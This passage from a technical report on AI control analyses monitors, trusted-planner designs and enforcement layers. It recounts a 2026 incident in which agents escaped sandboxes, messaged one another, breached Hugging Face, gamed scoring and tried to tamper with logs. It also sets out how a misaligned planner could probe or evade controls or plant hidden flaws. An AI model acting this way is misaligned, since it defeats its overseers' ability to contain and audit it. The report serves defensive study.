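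A monitor's answers can also leak secrets. If the monitor has read a salary file, answering "approve" or "refuse" reveals at most one bit about it. Adding "ask a person" as a third option raises the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A written explanation has no such limit, but the monitor can still write its reasons to a log that only the operator reads.

### Rare harms and false alarms

A monitor that examines every action has to cope with how rare the harmful ones are. Suppose that an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and that the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones:

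real alarms = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if a monitor seldom flags harmless events. Axelsson made this argument about intrusion-detection software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In the paper's example, a system records 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even if the software detects both, it can flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless events if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that staff would soon stop responding to them.

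Flow rules can reduce the number of actions the monitor has to examine. Suppose they clear 95% of actions, none of them harmful. The monitor then examines 5,000 actions, including all 10 harmful ones, and raises 0.01 × 4,990 ≈ 50 false alarms alongside the same 9 real ones. About 15% of its alarms are now real, and a person could check all 59.

This result depends on the harmful actions failing the flow rules. The table, calculated for this report, shows what happens if some harmful actions pass. The figures are averages, so some are not whole numbers.

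| What the flow rules clear | Harmful actions the monitor examines | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 95% of actions, none of them harmful | 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 95% of actions, including half the harmful ones | 5 | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 95% of harmful and harmless actions alike | 0.5 | 0.45 | 50 | 0.9% |

The combination works worst for harms that only a monitor can detect. The second row is realistic if the harm is an email sending the salary file to Mallory, because the permitted-flow rule does not clear it. The last row is closer to the truth for misleading advice. A biased recommendation to the finance team has the same labels as an unbiased one, so the rules clear both. False alarms and detections of harmful actions then both fall by 95%.

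Existing products also let some actions skip review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use of Codex with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 run without review inside a sandbox that limits which files the agent can change and blocks network access. The reviewer examines the other 720 and refuses 7. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, partly because a model could act harmfully inside the sandbox without being reviewed. Claude Code lets the agent edit files in the user's project without consulting the classifier. Anthropic notes that people can review those edits later through version control, but a subtle flaw planted in the code would not trigger the classifier.

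The example also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. The actions left after the flow rules are applied are the unusual ones, such as payments to new accounts, and these may be harder for a monitor to judge. At a rate of 5%, the monitor would raise about 250 false alarms.

Real monitors can have false-alarm rates below 1%, but they then miss more harmful actions. Anthropic's classifier has a fast first stage that, in tests, flagged 8.5% of harmless tool calls and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower second stage checks whatever the first has flagged. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls but missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. At those rates, a monitor examining all 100,000 actions would raise about 400 false alarms and catch about 8 of the 10 harmful ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly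 treated something the user had said, such as "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as permission for the action. None of these tests used a planner that was choosing its actions to get past the classifier.

An operator could look for misleading work by reviewing whole tasks instead of single actions. If an average task takes 20 actions, 100,000 actions make up 5,000 tasks. By this report's own calculation, one review per task with a 1% false-alarm rate again gives about 50 false alarms, but no action is exempt from review. But a review at the end of a task comes too late to stop a payment, so the flow rules and the endorsing monitor would still have to handle irreversible steps. A reviewer may also be less accurate on a long record than on a single call.

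### Can a model be a gatekeeper?

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, objected that protections which rely on AI are unpredictable by nature. The same classifier might block a command today and allow a slightly reworded one tomorrow. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues for a gate with no language model in it. If ordinary software checks each action against fixed rules, persuasive text cannot change the outcome. The paper adds that such a gate guarantees only which actions go through, not how the model behaves within those limits.

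Defenders of monitors reply that a model can sit behind fixed rules and do nothing except narrow what they already allow:

allowed = (fixed rules allow the action) and (monitor approves it)

The agent can never do more than the fixed rules permit, even if the monitor fails. In Sapien's example, a planted line in the notes may cause the judge to rate a bad summary as good, but the agent can still send only one email, and only to Alice.

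Tiffany and colleagues tested this by assuming that an attacker controlled the agent completely and that the judge returned "yes" for every question. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies still ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, compared with 82.7% to 86.8% for a plain list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, compared with 32.4% for the list. With Sapien's policies, the agent completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than with no policy.

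Tiffany and colleagues' threat model includes an attacker who has altered the agent's weights, so their results also provide some evidence about a misaligned planner. But a language model writes each policy, and they assume that this model can be trusted. In their tests, the same model acted as the agent and wrote the policies, so a misaligned model could write itself a permissive policy.

Whether a monitor "only narrows" permissions also depends on which design it is compared with. FIDES, as Costa and colleagues designed it, lets a planner in a trusted context make consequential calls freely, so an endorsing monitor removes permissions. In the repaired design, a person approves each consequential call, so using the monitor instead adds permissions, because calls go ahead that no person has checked. OpenAI's description of Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" is accurate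 about the sandbox's rules, but a swap loosens control if the new reviewer is easier to fool than the old one. The classifier was not easier to fool in Anthropic's study of paid testers, where it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the people blocked 13.6%.

An endorsing monitor therefore needs an outer limit that it cannot change. In Claude Code, fixed "deny" and "ask" rules run before the classifier, and Anthropic instructs the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds the limit into every approval. An action must have permission for the resource, stay within the task's ceiling, have enough budget and receive any approval that policy requires. Even a person's approval cannot make up for a missing permission. When a person releases sensitive data, the release covers one exact payload and recipient, works once and leaves the data's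 labels unchanged.

In the salary file case, the monitor could be barred from approving any email that breaks the earlier rule about where recipients' addresses may come from. It could still refuse the email to Dana, which the rule allows, but it could never approve the one to Mallory.

### Errors that related models share

A second model adds less protection than its accuracy suggests if it tends to fail on the same cases as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models acting as judges also overrated weaker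 models, especially those from their own developer, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that choose the better of two answers. Three leading judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of independent judges:

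n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three judges from three companies therefore provided about as much evidence as one and a half independent judges would. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07.

To see what this could mean for monitoring, suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and that their misses are correlated in the same way as those judges' errors. The chance that both miss the same action is

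p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, both will miss the same action 1% of the time when their errors are independent. This rises to 1.6% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.07, and to 6% if it is 0.56, at which point the second monitor helps much less. These figures are this report's own calculation, and nobody has shown that misses of harmful actions are as correlated as errors in comparing answers.

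Shared errors also differ from shared aims. Two models can miss the same accounting mistake while trying to find it. But if a planner and its monitor share a bad aim, the monitor may recognise a harmful action and approve it anyway. Testing the monitor's accuracy on ordinary cases would not reveal this.

A model may also be more lenient with its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that monitors rated the same action more favourably when the conversation implied that they had taken it. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful computer actions. An enforcement layer can reduce this risk by presenting each action to the monitor in a fresh conversation, as somebody else's proposal.

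Using a small, older model as the monitor reduces shared errors and perhaps the chance of a shared aim. But Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risks and working out what the user intended. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, small open-weight judges made different mistakes from the leading models, but many more of them. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, yet the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

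## What happens if a weaker trusted model plans and the stronger model does the work?

An operator who doubts the planner could replace it with a small, older model instead of monitoring it. This less capable model, which the operator believes to be safe, receives the user's request, writes the plan and holds the tools. The stronger model, whose aims the operator doubts, becomes the worker. It reads files, drafts text or writes code in quarantine, and returns only data. The planner is then "trusted" in both senses, because it reads only trusted text and safety researchers are less likely to suspect it of scheming.

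### What the exchange gains

The doubted model can't send the salary file to Mallory, because it has no email tool, and it can't add a step to the plan. It can still return a false or harmful value, so the enforcement layer has to give its output a low-integrity label. FIDES doesn't do this by default, so a worker's answer based on trusted data counts as trusted. The change below is this report's own and mirrors the earlier repair for the planner:

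W(answer) = W(instructions) ∪ W(data) ∪ {worker}

The possible writers of the planner's calls are the developer, the user and the planner. If the operator accepts all three as sources, the planner can make consequential calls without approval, as in the original FIDES. A call requires an endorsement only if it needs a trusted argument and takes that argument from the worker. When the planner was the untrusted model, every payment and deletion required an endorsement.

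### Planning is the harder job

Willison noted that the worker can be the weaker model because its job is easier. The exchange gives the weaker model the harder job.

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang et al., 2025) paired planners and executors of different strengths on 84 tasks adapted from AgentDojo. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, the system completed about 30% of tasks, whether the executor was the same model or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the executor, it completed around 50%. PEAR's executor calls the tools and reports back freely, so these results reflect the models' ability, not the effect of isolation.

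*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest existing system to this design, a coding agent in which a small trusted model, GLM-5.3-Flash, writes every tool call and a stronger model, gpt-6.1-terra, has no tools. But the stronger model still plans. It reads the tools' output and proposes one step at a time, in at most 100 words, with an exact quotation from the user. The small model carries out only what the user's words support. In one test, the researchers added an unrequested job to the stronger model's copy of the request. The system finished the real task in 27 of 30 runs and never did the extra job. A reviewer that could only approve or refuse whole commands also blocked the extra job, but with it the system finished the real task in 16 of 30 runs.

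Wang and colleagues also tried giving the small model the whole task. On 30 requests to manage servers and files, many of them ambiguous, it took unauthorised actions in 15 runs, compared with 3 when the stronger model planned each step. When the small model worked entirely alone on a larger set, it took unauthorised actions in only 1 of 96 runs, but mainly because it did so little, leaving 92 unfinished. The unauthorised actions were honest mistakes, and none of the tests included a malicious planner.

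Training can make a small model a much better planner. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach an 8-billion-parameter model when to call stronger models and other tools. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5. But the small model reads whatever the stronger models return, without any quarantine. GPT-5 also judged the answers during training, so an operator who doubted GPT-5 would need a different judge.

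A commercial product has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a smaller model that calls the tools and consults a larger one when it gets stuck. On BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, advice from Opus raised Haiku's score from 19.7% to 41.2%. The advice enters Haiku's context as free text, so if the enforcement layer listed Opus as an untrusted writer, Haiku's context would become untrusted after the first consultation. Quarantine would then block the channel that produced the improvement.

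### Fixed and data-dependent tasks

The planner needs such a channel for data-dependent tasks, because it can't fix all their steps in advance as it can for data-independent ones. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks this way, and their percentages convert to 77 data-independent tasks and 20 data-dependent ones. The planner can complete 26 of the data-independent tasks just by passing stored data between tools, while the other 51 also need a worker to process text. Banking and Slack account for 16 of the 20 data-dependent tasks.

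Having a weaker trusted model plan for a stronger worker works best when the plan is short and fixed but the work is hard, as in translating a contract or fixing a bug. This design adds little when the worker only has to copy an address out of an email, since a weak model can do that too.

In a data-dependent task, the planner has to rely on information from the untrusted worker. One of Costa and colleagues' examples asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The worker answers yes or no, and the planner acts on the answer. Limiting the answer to one bit guards against injected instructions, but a misaligned worker can still falsely answer "no" and cause the user to miss the meeting.

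Telling the planner less can leave it without information it needs. In *Kaer* (2026), a system for teams of agents, the planner receives only a fixed template when a subtask fails. The tasks the system could not solve typically required information found during the run, such as the location of a data source.

### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking seems to need new information at every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a planner could work without that information by having it write a complete program before any model looks at the screen. As the program runs, a worker that can read images describes the screen, and another quarantined call checks the description against a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible". The interpreter uses the answer to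 choose a branch, and the worker supplies the coordinates for the next click. These plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, the design in the study retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improved smaller open models by up to 19%. Both figures depend on repeated attempts.

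- **The 57%.** Claude Sonnet 4.5, working without isolation, solved 109 tasks in one attempt each. With Claude as the worker, the isolated system solved 62 of those 109 within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first.
- **The 19%.** UI-TARS, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 24.4% alone and 29.0% as the worker, a relative gain of 19%. The higher score allowed three attempts and the lower one only one. Both scores also include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes automatically. Without those, and with one attempt each, UI-TARS solved 60 of 339 tasks alone and 51 as the worker.

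In both cases the small model was the worker, and the study's cost figures list GPT-5 as the planner, so neither figure measures a weak planner directing a stronger worker. If anything, the results suggest that a strong planner can make up for a weak worker. On one set of 60 tasks, three very different workers each completed between 65% and 68% of them within five attempts.

A separate test varied the planner and kept UI-TARS as the worker. Given five attempts per task, GPT-5 solved 12 of 17 tasks, Grok-4 solved 10, and three open-weight planners solved 4 or 5. Foerster and colleagues conclude that the planner's quality matters most. But 17 tasks is a small sample, and none of the nine planners was the kind of small model an operator might choose for safety. General ability can't fully explain the differences, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 5 tasks. The less successful planners often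 left out fallback branches.

Developers can supply some of that skill themselves. With only generic instructions, the system solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. It solved 35 when the instructions included routines for checking the screen and recovering from failed clicks, along with a tool for testing predictions. A weak planner might also benefit, but the study didn't test one.

The worker also kept considerable influence in this study. About 24 of the 40 branches in an average plan depended on a quarantined model's answers, and the worker decided where to click. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data-flow policies because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. They argue that to divert a payment, an outsider would need a plan that already included one and would have to corrupt at least two of the worker's answers consistently. A misaligned worker gives all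 the answers itself, so it could easily keep them consistent. The claim that a worker can't choose actions is therefore much stronger for a tool like `send_email` than for a mouse click.

### A patch written by the worker

The following example is this report's own. A company's billing program wrongly charges a late fee to customers who pay on the due date, and the user asks the agent to fix it. Only the user can edit the program. The trusted planner writes:

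```
code  = read_file("late_fees.py")
patch = ask_worker("Stop charging people who pay on the due date", code)
apply_patch("late_fees.py", patch)
run("late_fees.py")
```

The patch's label lists its possible writers as {developer, user, planner, worker}. This correctly records that the worker may have shaped the patch, but it can't show whether the patch is sound. The last line of the plan then restores much of the influence that quarantine took from the worker. The worker has no tools, but its code runs with all the billing program's permissions, so the patch can send email if that program can. The enforcement layer should therefore block the patched file from running until someone has endorsed the patch.

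Suppose two possible patches have the same label. One changes `paid >= due` to `paid > due`, which fixes the bug. The other makes the same change but also exempts one of the company's 100,000 customers from late fees.

| Grounds for endorsement | Correct patch | Patch with the hidden exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the changed lines | Passes | Fails if the reviewer notices the exemption |
| Test of the case in the request | Passes | Passes |
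| Tests of 300 random customers paying late | Passes | Passes 99.7% of the time |
| Proof that the fee rule holds for every customer | Passes | Fails |

A patch this short is easy to review, but a long one is harder, especially if the reviewer is a weaker model than the one that wrote it. The reviewer also needs the right evidence. In a version of Wang and colleagues' test with clearer requests, 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything changed a wrong target, because no trusted model could see the servers to check which ones the user meant. But earlier research they cite found that a monitor was much better at telling sabotage from honest work when it saw finished code than when it saw only a plan. This favours swapping the roles so that the untrusted model produces the code instead of the plan.

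Nobody has to understand the patch to test it, but testing does mean running it, so the tests should run in a sandbox without real customer data or network access, and separate software should record the results. Random tests are much better at finding ordinary mistakes than faults deliberately made rare. If a fault affects a fraction f of cases, n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For an honest mistake affecting 1% of customers, 300 tests would all miss it about 5% of the time. The hidden exemption affects one customer in 100,000, so the same 300 tests would nearly always miss it.

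A proof covers every customer, but it establishes only the property it states. A patch could satisfy the fee rule and still email the customer list to a stranger, unless the specification also limited what the program may access. The worker can write the proof if a small trusted checker verifies it. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) calls this arrangement "untrusted producer, trusted checker".

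Most patches won't have a complete specification to check a proof against, so the operator will have to rely on review and testing. The operator can reduce the risk by endorsing the patch only for use in the billing program and removing any permissions that program doesn't need. If the program has no network access, a missed fault may still produce wrong bills, but it can't send the customer list anywhere.

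### When planner and worker are copies of one model

Developers often use the same model for both jobs, as Costa and colleagues did with GPT-4o in most of their FIDES experiments. If the operator doubts that model's aims, swapping which copy plans and which does the work changes nothing. This report therefore extends the labels and suggests that the planner and worker should count as a single writer, m. If the operator accepts m as a source, the worker's patch doesn't need endorsement just because m wrote it. If the operator doesn't accept m, every consequential call by the planner needs endorsement.

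Separating the copies still has some value. A backdoor triggered by text in a document would activate only in the worker, which has no tools. If the planner commits to its program in advance, the worker also can't send it messages. But copies with the same bad aim may not need to communicate. The planner could leave out a review step and the worker could write a harmful patch, without either knowing what the other had done.

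*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building agents that plan before they act, recommends that a model checking the plan use a different prompt, persona or model from the planner, so that it doesn't repeat the planner's mistakes. Of these options, only a different model has different weights, and it may still be closely related to the planner. When Su and colleagues let GPT-5 choose which models to call, it called GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family, most of the time. An operator who wants an independent worker should therefore choose it directly rather than let the planner choose.

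## Can the enforcement layer withstand a capable model?

Whichever models an operator picks as planner and worker, the enforcement layer must withstand attempts to bypass it. The permitted-flow rule keeps the salary file from Mallory only if the planner can't send anything except through the layer, can't edit its rules and can't exploit a bug in its code. This was less of a concern for FIDES and CaMeL, because the attacker they were designed to stop was an outsider whose text reached the system through a model. A misaligned planner could attack the layer itself. In 2026, without instructions from an outsider, agents at OpenAI broke through the software that isolated them.

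### The conditions for enforcement

A component belongs to the trusted computing base if the system's security depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes three conditions for such a base from older work on operating systems:

- Complete mediation: the layer checks every request before it takes effect, and no route avoids the check.
- Tamper resistance: the model can't change the layer's code, rules or labels.
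- Small size: the base does little enough that people can examine all of it, and it offers an attacker few places to probe.

A separate principle, least privilege, limits the damage when one of these conditions fails. Each component gets only the permissions its task requires. A planner writing an agenda needs the calendar but not the salary file, so an operator following the principle would keep that file out of the session. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, warns of the opposite arrangement, where whoever takes over an agent gains access to every account whose credentials the agent holds.

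In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) describe a control program that runs separately from the agent and that every consequential action must pass through. They say it must "fail closed", meaning that the action doesn't happen if the program is unreachable or returns an error. Otherwise a planner could escape the checks by crashing the checker. They compared their program with three other systems for governing agents and found that in all three, the agent's side calls the check. An agent that can rewrite its own software could remove that call.

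### What a planner–worker system has to trust

The table is this report's own list for a system like CaMeL or FIDES, with an invented failure for each part.

| Component | Its job | How a failure could expose the salary file |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter or agent loop | Run only calls that have passed the check | An oddly written program reaches the email tool unchecked |
| Label tracking | Give each value the labels of everything it came from | A converted copy of the file loses its list of readers |
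| Policy and permission records | State who may read what, and which rules bind each tool | An administrator adds the wrong group of readers |
| Variable store | Keep hidden values from the planner | An error message quotes the hidden text |
| Parts of tools that enforcement relies on | Do exactly what the approved call describes | The email tool expands a group address to include Mallory after the check |
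| Approval screen | Show the person the real call | A long file name pushes the recipient out of view |
| Operating system, sandbox and network | Close every route around the layer | The planner runs a program that opens its own connection |

The guarantee holds only if all seven parts work. If each had a 98% chance of withstanding a particular planner, independently of the others, the chance that all seven did would be 0.98⁷, or about 87%.

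Tools are easy to misjudge. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves most of them outside the trusted base and brings in only the parts that enforcement needs. Choosing those parts requires knowing everything a tool can do. FIDES lets harmless calls run without satisfying either rule. Fetching a web page sends the page's address to an outside server, even though the call may look harmless. The paper describes a similar mistake in Claude Code, where Anthropic required approval for many commands that could send data out but overlooked an ordinary one that could do so as a side effect.

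The same paper describes a wider problem, which it calls the semantic gap. An operating system can't apply a policy written in terms of salaries, because it handles files, programs and connections. A check on tool calls can take more of the task into account, but it misses whatever a program does after the call has started it. An agent that can run programs therefore needs checks at several levels, which enlarges the trusted base.

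### When the model itself is the attacker

A misaligned planner has a direct connection to the enforcement layer, so it can submit unusual requests, see which ones the layer blocks, and try again in the next session. A person trying to hijack a planner, by contrast, has to put the whole attack into a piece of text and hope that the planner acts on it.

How much of the enforcement layer a planner can attack depends on what it may submit. CaMeL's planner submits a whole program, so it could exploit any bug in how the interpreter handles strange code. SPA's planner can submit only six kinds of step, which leaves less room for such bugs. The worker has no tools, but the software that reads its answers may also have flaws. An office assistant that can only request a few fixed calls has few ways to attack anything. A coding agent has many more, because it can run its own programs and may even have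 permission to edit the repository where the company keeps its policies. Dobrin and Chmiel require that the agent have no write access to the control's code or settings, which would rule out that permission.

Numbers matter as well. Suppose that each copy of an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way through, independently of the rest. With 1,200 copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is

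1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

If the copies can't communicate, one or two of them get out. If they can, the first to get out can tell all the others how. The OpenAI incident involved about that many agents, and they could communicate.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Their agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that in many cases had no internet access and no permitted way to reach other agents. The sandboxes could, however, reach a shared service for downloading software packages. OpenAI found that agents misused this service by leaving messages in it for one another and by getting it to contact the internet for them.

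The breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, followed in July, during tests of hacking ability that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards. Agents that were stuck on a task looked for answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face's systems and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes between 7 and 13 July. The agents had a general method of cheating within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs.

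OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded similar cheating and partly to tasks that gave agents no safe way to give up. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some agents declined to take part once they saw what the others were doing, and some noted that an action was probably unauthorised but took it anyway.

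According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the principle of complete mediation failed because nothing checked the requests that the package service made for the agents, even though the sandboxes blocked direct connections. Least privilege failed because access meant for downloading packages also allowed arbitrary internet requests. The service's shared storage also let information pass between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

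These agents had no planner–worker split and no information-flow labels, so the incident didn't test CaMeL or FIDES. But both would be vulnerable to the same kind of mistake. In their terms, OpenAI had treated the package service as a tool for reading data when it could also send data.

### The dispute over containment

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, helped investigate the incident at OpenAI's offices. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle". Developers can strengthen a sandbox, she argues, but in six months the agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motives they will search for the remaining holes. Events since July partly support her view. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, reports that in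 September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after catching an agent in contact with an outside chatbot.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident shows enforcement was incomplete, not that containment must fail. The paper argues that explicit rules have advantages over a model's good behaviour. People can read a rule to see why the layer refused an action, and they can compare the rule and the software with a specification. They can also tighten a rule without allowing anything it previously blocked.

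That last advantage comes with a condition, that enforcement is correct, and much of the disagreement is about the condition. Write P for the actions that the policy permits and F for the forbidden actions that flaws in the software let through. (The notation is this report's own.) What the agent can actually do is

P ∪ F.

Tightening the policy shrinks P but not F. Cotra worries about F because a more capable agent will find more of it. Defenders of containment answer that engineers can shrink F too, by building smaller and simpler layers. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes tests in which a model specialised in hacking escaped an ordinary virtual machine but did not escape a minimal one built for security in the time it had. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes a more ambitious proposal, Guillotine, as a hardware-enforced containment system for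 potentially rogue models, with fail-safes and no connection to outside networks.

An article in The National Interest (2026) holds people responsible for reducing the model's safety limits, designing the test environment, and supplying the tool that reached the internet, and it calls each of those decisions "reviewable and preventable". That is fair for those decisions, since a reviewer who asked what the package service could do with its internet access might have spotted the danger. But the agents also used flaws in that service that nobody had known about, and a review of OpenAI's decisions would not have revealed them.

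OpenAI's attempted repair is evidence against optimism about enforcement, because fixing one route at a time did not keep up with agents that were looking for others. In early July, OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. According to OpenAI's timeline, the rebuild was completed on 8 July and the agents got back onto the internet the same day.

Still, the container that failed was a weak one, because it relied on a large general-purpose product with its own internet access. An office planner that can only request a dozen fixed calls would be much easier to confine, so the defenders have the better argument there. Cotra's warning is harder to answer for agents that write and run code, since their work requires the kind of access that OpenAI's agents misused.

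A container is also much more likely to hold if few of the agents inside try to get out. When OpenAI repeated the hacking tasks with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But an operator who suspects the planner's aims can't count on few agents trying to escape, and a planner that behaved well only under familiar instructions would produce the same drop in attacks.

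### Why containment doesn't replace detection

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening. The table combines OpenAI's own account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reported the alert on 27 June.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the people who led the July response |
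| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashed the package service | The security team rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

These warnings mattered because the container was imperfect, so the harm depended on how long the agents continued after the first sign of trouble. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock systems down after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what models can do. Security specialists quoted in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) were less surprised by the breakouts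 than by the laboratories' inability to see them in real time.

In AISI's case the same month, by contrast, the agents already had open internet access, so they had nothing to break out of. But OpenAI reports that AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI improved its monitoring with examples of what the agents had done. The run continued on 27 June, but OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

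An enforcement layer's records can help detect a misaligned planner. Repeated requests for forbidden calls expose the planner, provided that somebody reads the refusals and the planner can't erase them. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs show why the second condition matters. Dobrin and Chmiel's program keeps an append-only record, partly signed with a key that neither the program nor the agent holds, and separate software checks for actions that took effect without passing the expected checkpoints. An operator would want that record to include refused calls as well as allowed ones.

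Records help less against a careful planner. The Future of Life Institute describes an agent as a possible insider threat that could gather data and influence through steps that are each permitted and raise no alarm on their own. Large records are also hard to use. The outside investigators had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts, and they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. According to Cotra, the investigators don't believe that this agent deceived them, but they can't confirm it.

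### What "provably secure" covers

Researchers who propose requiring a proof before each action make the strongest claims about enforcement. Wu and colleagues assume that the model can't bypass their checker, but they expect the model's planning to exceed human oversight. They leave out side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing. They describe their stance as pessimism about the model and optimism about the checker. This combination is odd, because people wrote the checker, and a model that surpasses its overseers might well find mistakes they missed.

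The central guarantee is that the states an agent can reach never include a forbidden one:

S_reach ∩ S_forbidden = ∅.

To work out S_reach, the proof needs a list of possible actions and a description of what each one does. In the OpenAI incident, the description was where things went wrong. A formal model might have contained an action called "download a package", with the effect that a package arrives. A solver would have approved it correctly, and the agents would still have reached the internet, because the real service could do more than the model of it recorded. (The application to the incident is this report's own.)

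Dobrin and Chmiel prove the narrower claim that their program's decision function fails closed. They checked this with a solver on a model of the function, then with a second tool on the code that runs. Checking the running code removes one gap between the proof and the system, but others remain. They assume that the machine the agent runs on, the network checkpoints and the systems that hold the operator's keys are secure. This part of the trusted base failed at OpenAI. They also keep rules that an operator needs to change while the system is running in a separate program, which the proof doesn't cover. Among the dangers they say they don't address are leaks through the pattern of approvals and refusals, and an operator who signs a malicious policy.

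Their tests are weaker evidence than their proof. They built an adversary that drove an AI system from their own company to attempt 1,000 self-modifications, and the program refused all 704 that targeted the safety-critical core. This result only covers attacks the designers thought of. Even a large number of passed tests can still miss problems. When they translated the program from Python to Rust, the two versions agreed on all 1,000 prepared cases, but a daily comparison against the live system later found nine differences that the routine check on code changes had missed.

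The proofs about labels depend on the same kind of assumption. Costa and colleagues' analysis of FIDES and Dongol's theorems about CaMeL-style tags describe mathematical models in which every value keeps its label. If the real software dropped the label when converting a salary file to another format, the theorems would still be true but would no longer apply to the company's system.
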